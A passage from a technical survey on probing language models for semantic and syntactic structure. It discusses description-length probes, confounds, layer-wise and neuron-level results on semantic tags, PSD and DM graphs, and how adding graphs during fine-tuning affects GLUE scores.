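$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j \in \text{block } i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{i-1}(z_j \mid h_j)}$$

Alice and Bob have no trained probe for the first block, so each label in it takes the full $\log_2 K$ bits, about 6 for 66 semantic tags. They then train identical probes $q_1$ on that block, use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits if the probability is 0.9. The blocks start at 0.1% of the data and roughly double each time, so a probe that learns from few examples saves bits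 early. In practice, the experimenter trains an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data and adds up the losses.

The other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights whose exact values don't matter. It also removes unnecessary units from the probe. The hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units to between 33 and 75 for parts of speech, and to between 137 and 481 for the control task.

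Description length can rank tasks correctly when accuracy does not. At ELMo's layer 0, a large probe scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on random control labels, which are easier to get right because each word always has the same one. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode random labels better than grammar. With the online code, however, the part-of-speech labels took 173,000 bits to describe, compared with 302,000 for the control labels. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

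On semantic roles, Voita and Titov's two methods agree only on the order of the representations, although Voita and Titov say that the methods agree. With the variational code, ELMo's random layer 1 saves 105,000 bits over layer 0, more than half of what the trained layer saves. With the online code it saves 16,000, less than a tenth. The measured benefit of an untrained network thus depends heavily on the code. On deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code even gives a slightly shorter length for the random layer 2 than for the trained one. Code lengths also grow with the amount of data and depend on the probe's design and training, so they are safest for comparing representations on the same labelled sentences with the same code. A layer 0 baseline is still needed, since labels that follow from word identity also compress well.

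### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues made a more basic objection to probing. Let $S$ be a sentence, $f(S)$ the vectors that a model computes for it, and $Z$ the labels. Processing data cannot add information about the labels, so $f(S)$ contains at most as much as $S$. If different sentences always get different vectors, one can in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, and the sentence contains no more than the vectors do. Together,

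$$I(Z;S) \;\ge\; I(Z;f(S)) \;\ge\; I(Z;f^{-1}(f(S))) \;=\; I(Z;S)$$

A model's vectors must contain exactly as much information about semantic tags as the bare text does, and no experiment is needed to establish this. Pimentel and colleagues add that if probing measures information, larger probes are better, because a better classifier gives a closer estimate. They see no difference between a probe finding structure and a probe learning the task.

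The proof depends on the assumption that each word's vector is different in every sentence, so that one vector identifies the whole sentence. This assumption is made for BERT, but it does not fit every model. In a model that reads only from left to right, "Sarah" has the same vector at the start of "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book". The vectors of all the words together still determine the sentence, but one word's vector may not, and most probes for tags receive only one. The vectors at layer 0 of any model have the same limitation.

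Even where the theorem holds, it is little help in choosing between representations. It applies equally to an untrained network with random weights, and very nearly to the autoencoder that copied its input, yet both gave much lower scores than trained translation systems or ELMo. These networks differ in how easily a limited probe can extract the labels from limited data. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and recommend that future work properly define ease of extraction, which they did not attempt. Description length is one such definition. On this view, researchers keep the probe small deliberately because they are measuring ease of extraction, and a good score shows that a certain kind of classifier can get the labels from the vectors with a certain amount of training.

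Their experiments show how theory and practice differ. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, and trained the best probes they could. The table shows how much uncertainty about the label remained in English, in bits.

| | Parts of speech | Syntactic link labels |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 3.61 | 4.48 |
| fastText | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.23 | 0.45 |

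For parts of speech, BERT did worse than fastText in six of eleven languages. By the theorem, this could not happen with a perfect probe, so the probes must have failed to extract information that was there. Pimentel and colleagues also stress that BERT provides at most 12% more information than fastText, even on link labels. As with the translation systems, whether context seems to matter depends on the denominator. The 12% is a share of the original 4.48 bits, most of which the words alone account for, but BERT removes 55% of the 1.00 bit that fastText leaves unresolved.

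### Confounds

A score can pass all these tests and still reflect something other than the intended property. For links between words, the obvious alternative is distance. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that syntactic probes get worse as words move apart, and also tested them on sentences built to mislead. In "The mouse by the cat moves", for example, the subject is "mouse", but "cat" is next to the verb. The probes often linked the verb to the nearer noun, and wrong analyses outnumbered right ones. They did worse when the two nouns agreed in number and either could grammatically have been the subject.

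One likely cause is the training text, in which most links join neighbouring words. The model may also encode such sentences imperfectly, or in a form that a linear probe distorts. On ordinary text, the probes were far more accurate than the model's raw vectors or a baseline that uses only distance, so nearness alone does not explain their accuracy. But semantic dependency graphs record relations like the link from "moves" to "mouse", so sentences with a distracting noun are worth scoring separately.

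For semantic tags, the most likely confounds are word identity and part of speech. Conditional probing controls for a confound by adding it to the probe's input. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) instead reverse the direction of the probe. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that reconstructs a word's vector from known features of the word. They then remove one group of features, refit the regression, and measure how much less of the variation in the vectors it explains. If grammar mattered only because it correlates with word identity, removing the grammatical features while keeping the lexical ones would make no difference.

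The test on BERT used fastText vectors as the lexical features, while the grammatical features included parts of speech, link labels and positions in the syntax tree. Removing the lexical features made the reconstruction worse, and removing the grammatical features did too, though by less. BERT's vectors therefore reflect grammar beyond what the words alone would predict.

The method also shows when a property is easy to decode but makes up little of the representation. Shen and colleagues trained a speech model to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the model's top layers, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers.

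Shen and colleagues did not include semantic tags, but adding them to the lexical and grammatical features would directly test whether the tags explain anything more. But a feature group's measured contribution depends partly on how many features it has and how detailed they are, so 66 tags would be at a disadvantage against fastText vectors with hundreds of numbers. The regression also misses nonlinear patterns, and any relevant property left out of the features could be the real source of an effect.

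## Reading results by layer, tag and relation

Belinkov and colleagues concluded from their translation experiments that lower layers tend to be better for parts of speech and higher layers for meaning. The recurrent networks they used are now outdated, and later work on language models has found semantic information in other layers. Their results are still worth reading closely because the conclusion rests on small differences and the averages hide most of the interesting detail.

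### A gain of 0.4 points

In their first study, Belinkov and colleagues probed every layer of the encoder, the half of a translation system that reads the source sentence. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five target languages.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic tags | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Parts of speech | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
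| Semantic tags, encoder reading both ways | 81.9 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Semantic tags, three-layer encoder | 81.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 | |
| Semantic tags, two-layer encoder | 82.0 | 88.5 | 88.7 | | |

Almost all the improvement comes at layer 1, the first layer to include context. From layer 1 to layer 4, accuracy on semantic tags rises by only 0.4 points, with a dip in between, and accuracy on parts of speech falls by 0.1 points. Making the encoder bidirectional adds three to four points, many times more than the upper layers add.

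The gain from layer 1 to layer 4 also varies with the target language. It is 0.9 points for Spanish, 0.6 for French, 0.4 for Arabic, 0.2 for Russian and zero for Chinese. All but the Chinese result are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with a test set of 265,500 words, even small differences can be significant. A gain of 0.4 points is about 1,100 words, and the 0.1-point gap between the Arabic and French systems at layer 4 is also significant. Because the test takes the trained networks as given, it can't show whether the layers' scores would fall in the same order in a second English-to-Russian system trained from different random starting weights.

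Belinkov and colleagues reprinted these results without the Chinese column in the journal version of their longer study, and wrote that layer 4 improves on layer 1 for all target languages. That is true of the four languages left in the table, but anyone who reads only the later paper will miss that Chinese is an exception.

They attributed the gain to higher layers representing the sentence more globally, and suggested that layer 1 may not receive enough context for semantics. Results from the smaller encoders are evidence against this. Layer 1 of the two-layer encoder scores 88.5%, more than the top layer of the four-layer encoder. The top layer also scores highest in all three left-to-right encoders, which have two, three and four layers. The translating half of the system takes its input from the top layer, so that layer's position next to the output may matter more than its depth.

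### Two ways to score a class

Belinkov's group scored semantic tags at both the fine and coarse levels. In one method, they trained a probe to predict the 13 coarse classes directly. In the other, they trained it on the fine tags, then pooled the results for all the tags in each class and computed one F1 for the class.

Suppose a test set has ten words from the logic class, some tagged AND and some DIS, and no word outside the class wrongly receives a logic tag.

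| | Probe on layer 1 | Probe on layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right fine tag | 7 | 9 |
| Wrong tag, but still a logic tag | 2 | 0 |
| Tag from another class | 1 | 1 |
| F1 from pooled fine tags | 14/19 = 0.74 | 18/19 = 0.95 |
| F1 for the coarse class | 18/19 = 0.95 | 18/19 = 0.95 |

For simplicity, the last row groups the fine predictions. Both probes give a logic tag to nine of the ten words, so their coarse scores are equal. Layer 4 is better only at telling AND from DIS, which doesn't affect the coarse score. If the fine and coarse scores rise together, the higher layer is probably better at recognising the class itself.

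In the translation experiments, most classes scored higher at deeper layers on both measures. Overall accuracy was only slightly higher on coarse classes than on fine tags, which suggests that most mistakes confused tags from different classes. The comparison isn't exact, since each level had its own probe. A probe trained on coarse classes has to treat "every", "if" and the full stop as one category, so it may do worse than a probe trained on fine tags whose predictions are grouped afterwards. Grouping the fine predictions avoids this problem and needs no second probe.

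### Which classes gain from depth

The discourse class, which covers subordination, coordination and apposition, improves most from layer 1 to layer 4. The classes for logic, comparison, events and tense also improve, as does the class that separates roles such as "boxer" from concepts such as "wheel". Belinkov and colleagues reasoned that these distinctions go beyond a word's form.

Modality is the clearest exception, with better results from layer 1 than from layer 4. The class consists of a few mostly unambiguous words, such as "not", "must" and "might". Belinkov's group suggested that the probe only has to memorise them, and that this is easier in lower layers, where a word's identity is more readily available.

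The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the class containing "every", "some", "and" and "or" also has a small vocabulary, yet it gains from depth. The difference is probably that "and" and the comma change tags with context, while "must" rarely does. An experimenter can check this by scoring ambiguous and unambiguous words separately within each class. Running a control task with random labels on each layer would also show whether memorising gets harder in higher layers.

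Higher layers don't significantly improve results for names either, although telling a person from an organisation looks like the kind of abstraction they should help with. Belinkov and colleagues offered two explanations: the translation system may not learn these types well, or too many of the names may be missing from its vocabulary. In a word-based system, all missing words share one stored vector, so the probe would have to guess the type of name from context alone. Scoring known and unknown names separately would help to decide between the two explanations.

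### Disagreements over "and"

To understand the gain in the discourse class, Belinkov's group listed, for each discourse tag, the first three cases in the test set that the layer 4 probe tagged correctly and the layer 1 probe tagged incorrectly. For subordination, the words were "as", "after" and "because", each introducing a clause. The layer 1 probe gave them tags typical of prepositions. For apposition, it tagged commas that introduce a description as meaningless punctuation.

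The cases of "and" are less straightforward. The tag should be COO when the word joins clauses and AND when it joins shorter phrases.

| Phrase | Label in the data | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Judgement of Belinkov's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "they would not sign and insisted on changes" | COO | AND | COO | label correct |
| "lame gait and wrinkled skin" | COO | AND | COO | label probably wrong |
| "captures and stores carbon emissions" | AND | AND | COO | label wrong |
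| "stopping and shaking hands" | AND | AND | COO | layer 4's answer justifiable |

In the second row, layer 4 gets credit for matching an incorrect label. In the third, its answer is correct but counts as an error because the label is wrong. They printed six disagreements over "and", and judged three of the labels to be wrong or probably wrong. Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the judges knew which layer had given each answer. But the labels are silver, and errors of this kind could create or hide a gain as small as 0.4 points.

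The same comparison is useful in any probing study. The difference in accuracy between two layers depends only on the words they label differently, which are a small part of the test set. A person can relabel a random sample of these words without seeing which layer produced which label, and the experimenter can then recompute the difference.

These examples also show a limit of the main experiments, whose encoders read only from left to right. The vector for "and" held no information about the words after it, so a probe had to predict whether a clause or a noun followed from the earlier words alone. Some of the mistakes blamed on shallow layers may therefore be due to the reading direction.

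### Relations in PSD

In their longer study, Belinkov and colleagues probed for the labels of PSD links. The probe scored 81.5% for English and 87.8% for Czech, removing 57% and 67% of the baseline's errors, respectively. Czech may be easier because its data have fewer labels (64 versus 87 for English) and because Czech nouns have case endings that often indicate their roles.

The scores in the text of the preprint by Belinkov and colleagues are lower than those in its table, and the journal version repeats the mismatch. The semantic tagging score also differs, at 93.4% in the table and 91.4% in the text. Another table gives 86.4% for Czech with an ordinary Czech-to-English system. All these scores are far above the baselines, so the main finding stands, but a difference of a point or two from another study's results would mean little.

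The best single layer was the top one for the Czech-to-English and English-to-German systems, and the third of four for English-to-Czech. Joining all the layers worked best, although that also gave the probe four times as many weights. Training a system to translate into four languages rather than just Czech raised English accuracy from 78.8% to 81.2%. Better translation did not guarantee that roles were easier to recover. A larger Czech-to-English system translated slightly better than the ordinary one, but accuracy on Czech labels fell from 86.4% to 84.6%.

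The results for individual relations are more informative. The table lists the five English relations that gained most from layers above the first and the five that gained least, with the average distance between the linked words. The average distance over all relations is 3.34 words.

| Relation | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain most** | | |
| ACMP, accompaniment | He works without his glasses | 6.93 |
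| LOC, location | a match in a foreign country | 4.77 |
| DIR1, direction from | He made a step from the wall | 4.41 |
| BEN, beneficiary | He did it for their sake | 4.40 |
| ADDR-arg, addressee | He gave the child a toy | 3.69 |
| **Gain least** | | |
| PREC, link to preceding text | Hence, I'm happy | 7.73 |
| DIFF, difference | four days later | 2.54 |
| DISJ.member, member of an "or" list | "or" and a listed word | 2.22 |
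| RHEM, often negation | did not want | 2.17 |
| EXT, extent | "almost" and a quantity | 1.87 |

Belinkov and colleagues concluded that higher layers help most with loose, long-distance relations, but acknowledged that some of the most distant relations are not among those that gain most. PREC, for example, has the longest distance in the table and almost no gain. They attributed this to memorisation. Few words can fill this role, mainly "however", "moreover" and the like, so the probe can recognise them at any layer, no matter how far away the verb is. DIFF, DISJ.member and EXT lost accuracy in some of the higher layers.

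Memorisation may explain more of the table than distance does. In all five relations that gain least, one of the linked words ("hence", "later", "or", "not" or "almost") nearly determines the label. In four of the five that gain most, the label depends on a preposition, and PSD leaves prepositions out of the graph. For "He works without his glasses", the probe receives vectors for "works" and "glasses" but none for "without", so it can identify accompaniment only if one of those two vectors encodes information about the preposition. If memorisation is the explanation, PREC is not an exception.

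Comparing each relation's gain with its baseline accuracy would test this idea. The share of errors removed would also be a better measure than the gain in points, because a relation that the probe already labels correctly 98% of the time at layer 1 can gain at most two points.

### Individual neurons

A layer is still a large unit, and two further studies used semantic tags to look inside the vectors. They treat each number in a vector as a "neuron" and ask which neurons a probe relies on. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe on all the layers together and added a penalty on its weights $w$:

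$$\lambda_1 \sum |w| + \lambda_2 \sum w^2$$

The first term pushes weights to zero, so that the probe uses few neurons. The second keeps it from using only one of several neurons that carry the same information. After training, a neuron ranks high if it has a large weight, positive or negative, for at least one tag.

Their English-to-French system had about 2,000 neurons per word. The table shows semantic tagging accuracy when only some of those neurons are used. The most-frequent-tag baseline is 84.2%.

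| Neurons kept | Same probe, other neurons set to zero | Probe retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Top 10% | 51.5% | 85.6% |
| Bottom 10% | 16.3% | 73.4% |
| Top 20% | 74.2% | 87.8% |
| Bottom 20% | 20.7% | 80.8% |

Setting neurons to zero disrupts a probe that learned to use them, so the middle column shows only that the ranking reflects what this probe relied on. In the other column the probe is retrained, so its accuracy shows what the remaining neurons contain. Even the bottom 10% of neurons support an accuracy of 73.4%, which suggests that the information is widely duplicated, but that score is below the baseline and word identity alone could account for it.

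A language model trained on the same English text scored 86.0%, four points below the translation system. The training task may not explain this gap, because the language model read text in only one direction while the translation system read it in both.

Dalvi and colleagues also counted the neurons the probe needed for each tag. It needed only a couple for months of the year but many for locations. One neuron responded most strongly to nine names of months and, oddly, "presidential". The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) generalises this, reporting that categories with a fixed set of words occupy few neurons and open categories such as events occupy many. This finding reflects the probe as much as the network, because twelve month names are easier to pick out than thousands of place names, however the network represents them.

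*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to four language models. BERT has 9,984 neurons per word across all its layers, and 400 of them gave the same accuracy on semantic tags as the full set (92.1%). Selectivity rose from 5.8 to 27.2 points, which Durrani and colleagues took as a sign of less memorisation. Part of the rise comes from how they selected the neurons, because they chose the 400 to suit the semantic tags and used the same 400 to predict the random control labels.

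In BERT, the chosen neurons came from every layer, but mostly from layers 4 to 7 of 12. In the other three models, the largest share came from layer 1. This is nearly the opposite of the translation result, where the top layer was best.

Durrani and colleagues argued that one probe on all layers gives a sharper answer than separate probes, because the layers compete directly. But when several layers carry the same information, the penalty on the probe's weights influences which copy the probe uses. A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives, so much of what is readable at layer 1 may still be readable at layer 6, and the probe might use only the layer 1 copy. The penalty also favours neurons with large values, since they need only small weights. Neuron counts are therefore weak evidence about where information is absent, and experimenters should put all neurons on the same scale before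 ranking them.

### Where meaning is readable in newer models

Translation systems and language models may differ because their top layers are used for different things. A translation encoder's top layer gives the decoder a representation of the sentence to translate. A language model's top layer is used to predict a word, often the next one, which may no longer require the current word's meaning to be easy to extract.

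Studies of newer models fit this account. Graichen and colleagues found 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to read, most often the middle layers. They stress that these studies describe the encoding there as "stronger, rather than exclusive". They see a gradual, overlapping change from layer to layer, not separate stages for grammar and meaning.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, studied word meaning in ten models. Five read in both directions, like BERT, and five generate text from left to right, with up to 32 billion parameters. In place of semantic tags, they used 58 measures of words, mostly from psychology, such as how concrete, pleasant or frequent a word is. A linear probe predicted each measure from the word's vector at each layer. They obtained the vectors in three ways:

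- They gave the model the word by itself.
- They put the word in a fixed question, "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- They took 50 ordinary sentences containing the word and averaged its vectors.

Presenting words in isolation rather than in sentences lowered scores on every measure, moved the best layer later in the network and made the peak more pronounced. With context, the curves were flatter, staying at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the network. The effect of the method was about as large as the differences between models. A study that used only isolated words could therefore report a sharply located "semantic layer" that mostly disappears when the words appear in sentences.

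The order of the measures was more stable. Frequency and similar usage properties were most readable in earlier layers, and concreteness and emotional tone in later ones. For vectors averaged over sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.3, and above 0.7 for some pairs of models of the same type.

The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any measure in any model. This result depends partly on how Tikhomirova and Wulff define selectivity, which is the probe's $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the ratings that it explains) minus the $R^2$ of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. On new words the shuffled $R^2$ is negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting it raises the selectivity. For example, if one layer scores 0.50 on real ratings and −0.02 on shuffled ones, and another scores 0.48 and −0.10, the second has the higher selectivity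 (0.58 against 0.52) although it predicts the real ratings less well. In the models that read both ways, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain $R^2$. The evidence against the last layers is much stronger for the left-to-right models, where both figures were below 1%.

Unlike semantic tags, measures such as concreteness give a word the same rating in every sentence, so the study shows where knowledge about words is readable, but not where a model distinguishes the two uses of "herself".

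*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) comes closer to the tags by probing separately for a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. It covers 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. Inflection stayed readable throughout the layers, with linear probes scoring 90% or more at most layers in English. The dictionary form was easy to read in early layers but harder to read in later ones, especially in Turkish, where accuracy dropped from about 95% to 25%.

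Both results are relevant to the older findings. If word identity fades with depth, memorising "must" and "might" should get harder in higher layers, as Belinkov's group supposed. A probe can also get much of the information it needs to predict tags such as ENS and EPS from any layer, if inflection is readable in all of them.

Accuracy here also depends on which vector the probe reads. In the middle layers, probes recovered the dictionary form with 60–90% accuracy from the running vector that each layer updates, but with only 20–40% accuracy from the output of attention alone. Li and Subramani also found almost no selectivity for dictionary forms at any depth. This is almost inevitable, because a word's spelling nearly determines its dictionary form, so learning the pairs is hardly different from learning random labels.

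With curves this flat, naming a single best layer is misleading. Tikhomirova and Wulff also compute a centre of mass, which averages the positions of all the layers and weights each by how far it exceeds the worst one. For a network with $L$ layers, where $\Delta_\ell$ is the advantage of layer $\ell$ over the worst layer,

$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell/L)\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

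The same formula can be applied to accuracy scores. For the left-to-right translation encoders with four layers, it gives 0.63 for semantic tags and 0.62 for parts of speech. If layers 1 to 4 were all equally good, the result would be 0.625. By this measure, those networks encoded meaning in hardly any higher layers than grammar.

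## Comparing semantic with syntactic structure in language models

Language models learn by predicting words in text that has no labels for grammar or meaning. Probes recover grammar well from the models' vectors, but meaning is usually considered harder to recover. The size of this gap depends on which semantic labels the experimenter picks and, more than one might expect, on which layer the probe reads.

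### Roles in edge probing

Tenney and colleagues ran edge probing on eight kinds of label. They trained the probe on each model's context-free word vectors and again on vectors that include context. The table gives F1 for BERT-large, using a learned mix of its layers. The last column shows how much of the gap between the context-free score and 100 is closed by adding context.

| Labels | Words only | With context | Share covered |
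|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic links | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| Phrase types | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Core semantic roles | 76.3 | 94.6 | 77% |
| Other semantic roles | 76.9 | 86.9 | 43% |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Proto-roles, newspaper text | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
| Proto-roles, web text | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |

Coreference means that two phrases refer to the same thing. Proto-roles are properties of a participant in an event, such as whether someone who pushes is aware of pushing.

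Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps much more with syntax than with semantics. They added the BERT results in a later version of the paper, and the conclusion fits the older models better. With ELMo, context closed 50% of the gap between the context-free baseline and a perfect score on phrase types, and 35% on coreference. With BERT-large, context closed a larger share of the gap on coreference than on phrase types.

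Core roles, the numbered participants of a verb such as the one who pushes and the one who gets pushed, are the closest to semantic dependencies. Context helps with them as much as with syntactic links. Tenney's group noted that core roles follow syntax closely. The group also gave the word-only probe two words on either side, and the probe then captured 80–90% of ELMo's performance on core roles and on syntactic links. Much of what ELMo adds on these tasks is thus information about neighbouring words. Other roles, such as purpose, cause and negation, gained less from context, and more of their gain came from more distant words.

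This seems to conflict with the PSD results for translation systems, where modifiers such as location and accompaniment gained most from higher layers. The probes' different inputs may partly explain this. Edge probing supplies the whole phrase "in the capital", so even a word-only probe can use "in" to predict that the phrase is a location. A PSD probe gets only the vector for "capital", so context can add more.

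A task can also seem more semantic than it is. Context raised ELMo's score by 22 points on classifying relations between two nouns, such as cause and effect. But a word-only probe achieved more than 70% of that gain when it also received an unordered list of the words in the sentence, because a word like "caused" can identify the relation by itself.

### Tags and DM links

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of linear probe on three pairs of matching tasks, which allows a closer comparison. These are the probes' accuracies for BERT-base, with the share of layer 0 errors that the best layer removes.

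| Task | Layer 0 | Best layer | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.0% | 97.0% (layer 6) | 70% |
| Semantic tags | 82.3% | 93.7% (layer 6) | 65% |
| Detecting syntactic links | 83.0% | 88.8% (layer 9) | 34% |
| Detecting DM links | 80.3% | 86.7% (layer 9) | 33% |
| Labelling syntactic links | 83.5% | 95.9% (layer 8) | 75% |
| Labelling DM links | 80.4% | 93.2% (layer 8) | 65% |

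The semantic score is slightly lower in each pair, and the layer 0 score is lower too. Each semantic task peaks at the same layer as its syntactic partner, and in BERT-large the peaks are at most one layer apart. If BERT computed grammar first and meaning later, the semantic peaks should be in higher layers.

The result for tags is weaker evidence than the result for links because the tags are the silver ones, which a program derived mainly from parts of speech and entity types. The two tagging tasks should therefore give similar results. DM labels also overlap with syntax, although they come from a hand-corrected, grammar-based treebank. Liu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a single corpus, each on a different task, and then probed them for syntactic labels on web text. A network trained to label DM links did better than one trained as a language model on the same sentences.

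Processing text only from left to right lowers accuracy more on semantic tagging than on labelling semantic dependencies. An early GPT model that works this way reached 87.8% on semantic tags, six points below BERT-base, and 91.2% on DM labels, only two points below. In such a model, a word's vector cannot reflect later words. A tagging probe gets only that vector, while a labelling probe gets the vectors of both linked words, and the later one can reflect everything up to that point. The GPT model also processed only lower-case text, which makes names harder to tag.

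### Parsing whole graphs

Wu and colleagues found a much larger difference between grammar and meaning when they had the probe produce complete structures. Their ceiling was a full parser, trained while also updating RoBERTa. Their probe was the same parser without its hidden layers, trained while RoBERTa stayed frozen. They trained both for syntax trees and for DM graphs, using similar amounts of *Wall Street Journal* text.

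The syntactic score is the percentage of words with the right governor and the right label, and the DM score is labelled F1.

| | Syntax, ceiling | Syntax, probe | DM, ceiling | DM, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 95.2 | 81.7 | 94.2 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.3 | 77.7 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| BERT-base | 94.6 | 81.0 | 93.6 | 70.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, exact match | 50.3% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 3.1% |

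RoBERTa-base drops 13.5 points from ceiling to probe on syntax and 23.5 on DM. Three training runs gave nearly identical results, so chance does not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues concluded that pretraining makes predicate-argument structure less accessible than syntax. They based this conclusion on the drops and warned against comparing absolute scores on the two tasks.

Exact match falls more sharply but adds little information, because a probe with an F1 of 70.7 will hardly ever get every edge of a graph right. Unlabelled exact match is more informative: at 3.8%, it is barely higher than the labelled figure, so almost every graph that fails has errors in the links themselves. As with fully trained parsers, finding DM links is harder than labelling them.

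This helps reconcile the result with that of Liu and colleagues, who gave their link-detection probe equal numbers of real and false links rather than the hundreds of false links in a whole sentence.

### Other explanations for the drop

Unlike the probe, the ceiling has hidden layers and also updates the language model. Wu and colleagues did not separate these differences by testing a probe with hidden layers on a frozen RoBERTa. If such a probe scored 90 on DM, the structure would be present in the vectors, but in a form that the simpler probe could not extract. If it scored 72, the ceiling's higher score would come from updating the model.

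Classifiers with hidden layers can score much higher than linear ones. In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) trained classifiers of different depths on frozen BERT-base vectors to predict which words a graph connects. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. On syntactic links between a verb and its subject, a linear classifier scored 0.68 and one with two hidden layers scored 0.98. On the argument links of a semantic graph, the scores were 0.67 and 0.92. Their linear classifier is probably weaker than Wu's probe, since it scored only 0.56 at recovering syntax trees from vectors built from those same trees. Still, hidden layers might close much of Wu's gap, possibly by different amounts for the two tasks.

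The method of building the output also favours syntax, because Wu and colleagues could use their best-tree algorithm only for syntax. Suppose the probe gives the link from "plays" to "Haag" a probability of 0.4 and every other link to "Haag" less than 0.1. The tree algorithm has to attach "Haag" to something, so it will normally choose "plays". A separate decision on each link, as for DM, would normally reject that link because its probability is below one half. The tree algorithm helps a probe with uncertain predictions more than a parser with confident ones, so it narrows the gap between probe and ceiling on syntax but not on DM. Deciding on syntactic links separately too would show how much of the difference between syntax and DM this explains.

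The experiment also has no baseline without context. The drops would represent equal shares of the distance from baseline to ceiling if

$$\frac{13.5}{95.2-b_{\text{syntax}}}=\frac{23.5}{94.2-b_{\text{DM}}}$$

where each $b$ is the score of a probe on context-free vectors. With a DM baseline of 20, for example, the syntactic baseline would have to be about 53. Nothing in the layer 0 scores of Liu and colleagues hints at so large a difference, since their syntactic and DM scores are only about three points apart. The missing baseline is therefore a less likely explanation than the tree rule or the hidden layers.

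### Why the larger model did worse

RoBERTa-large scored four points below RoBERTa-base on syntax and three points below it on DM. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models do not necessarily provide better structural information. They do not specify which layer the probe reads, but in their later experiments they used RoBERTa's output vectors. If they did so here too, the choice of layer could account for the result. The accuracies of Liu and colleagues for detecting links show how:

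| | Syntactic links | DM links |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, best layer | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| BERT-large, best layer | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| BERT-base, last layer | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| BERT-large, last layer | 83.2% | 78.2% |

BERT-large's best layer scores higher than BERT-base's best layer, but its last layer scores lower than BERT-base's last layer. On DM links, BERT-large's last layer scores even lower than its layer 0. Tenney et al. found the same reversal in the averages over their whole set of tasks. BERT-large averaged 84.2 and BERT-base 84.8 when the top layer was joined to layer 0, but with a mix of all layers, BERT-large averaged 87.3 and BERT-base 86.3.

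The gap between syntax and semantics also depends on the layer probed. In BERT-large, syntactic links score 1.5 points higher than DM links at the best layer and 5 points higher at the last, so probing only the last layer makes semantics look further behind than it is elsewhere in the network. Repeating Wu's experiment on each layer would show whether the same is true of full parsing.

### Adding the graphs during fine-tuning

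Wu and colleagues next tested whether giving RoBERTa the graphs would help it on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One such task is judging whether one sentence follows from another. An existing parser produced a DM graph for each sentence. A second network on top of RoBERTa then updated each word's vector using the vectors of the words linked to it in the graph, with a different matrix for each DM label. It did this twice, so information could travel across two links. The classifier then used a summary of all the updated vectors.

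The average GLUE score with RoBERTa-base rose from 86.4 to 87.0. RoBERTa-large also gained 0.6 points. Several comparisons show what was responsible:

| Addition to RoBERTa-base | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.4 |
| DM graphs with labels | 87.0 |
| DM graphs without labels | 86.8 |
| Syntax trees | 86.7 |
| DM parsing as a second training task | 85.5 |

Syntax trees gave half the gain of the DM graphs, so the advantage specific to semantic structure is about 0.3 points. DM graphs without labels gave two thirds of the gain of the labeled graphs. The largest gains came on small datasets with few test items. On RTE, a test of inference, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.0%, a difference of five or six items out of 278. All these scores are from development data, and the graph network had more settings to tune than plain RoBERTa, so the true gain may be smaller.

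The pattern of improvement is easier to explain than its size. On a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead, RoBERTa often wrongly predicted that "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" implies "The banker stopped the actor". Adding the graphs raised accuracy on false inferences of this type from 68.1% to 71.0%. The graphs did not help where the answer depends on a word such as "if", because the graph of "the actor slept" looks much the same inside "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist". On another diagnostic set, scores rose for predicate-argument structure and logic but fell for word meaning and world knowledge.

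The benefit also shrank as training data increased. On a large inference dataset, the graphs added 2.6 points when RoBERTa had 392 training examples and 0.2 points when it had 392,000. RoBERTa can evidently learn most of what this task requires, given enough examples. This fits the high ceilings in the parsing experiment, where updating the model and adding the hidden layers brought DM almost level with syntax.

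### Building a graph while generating

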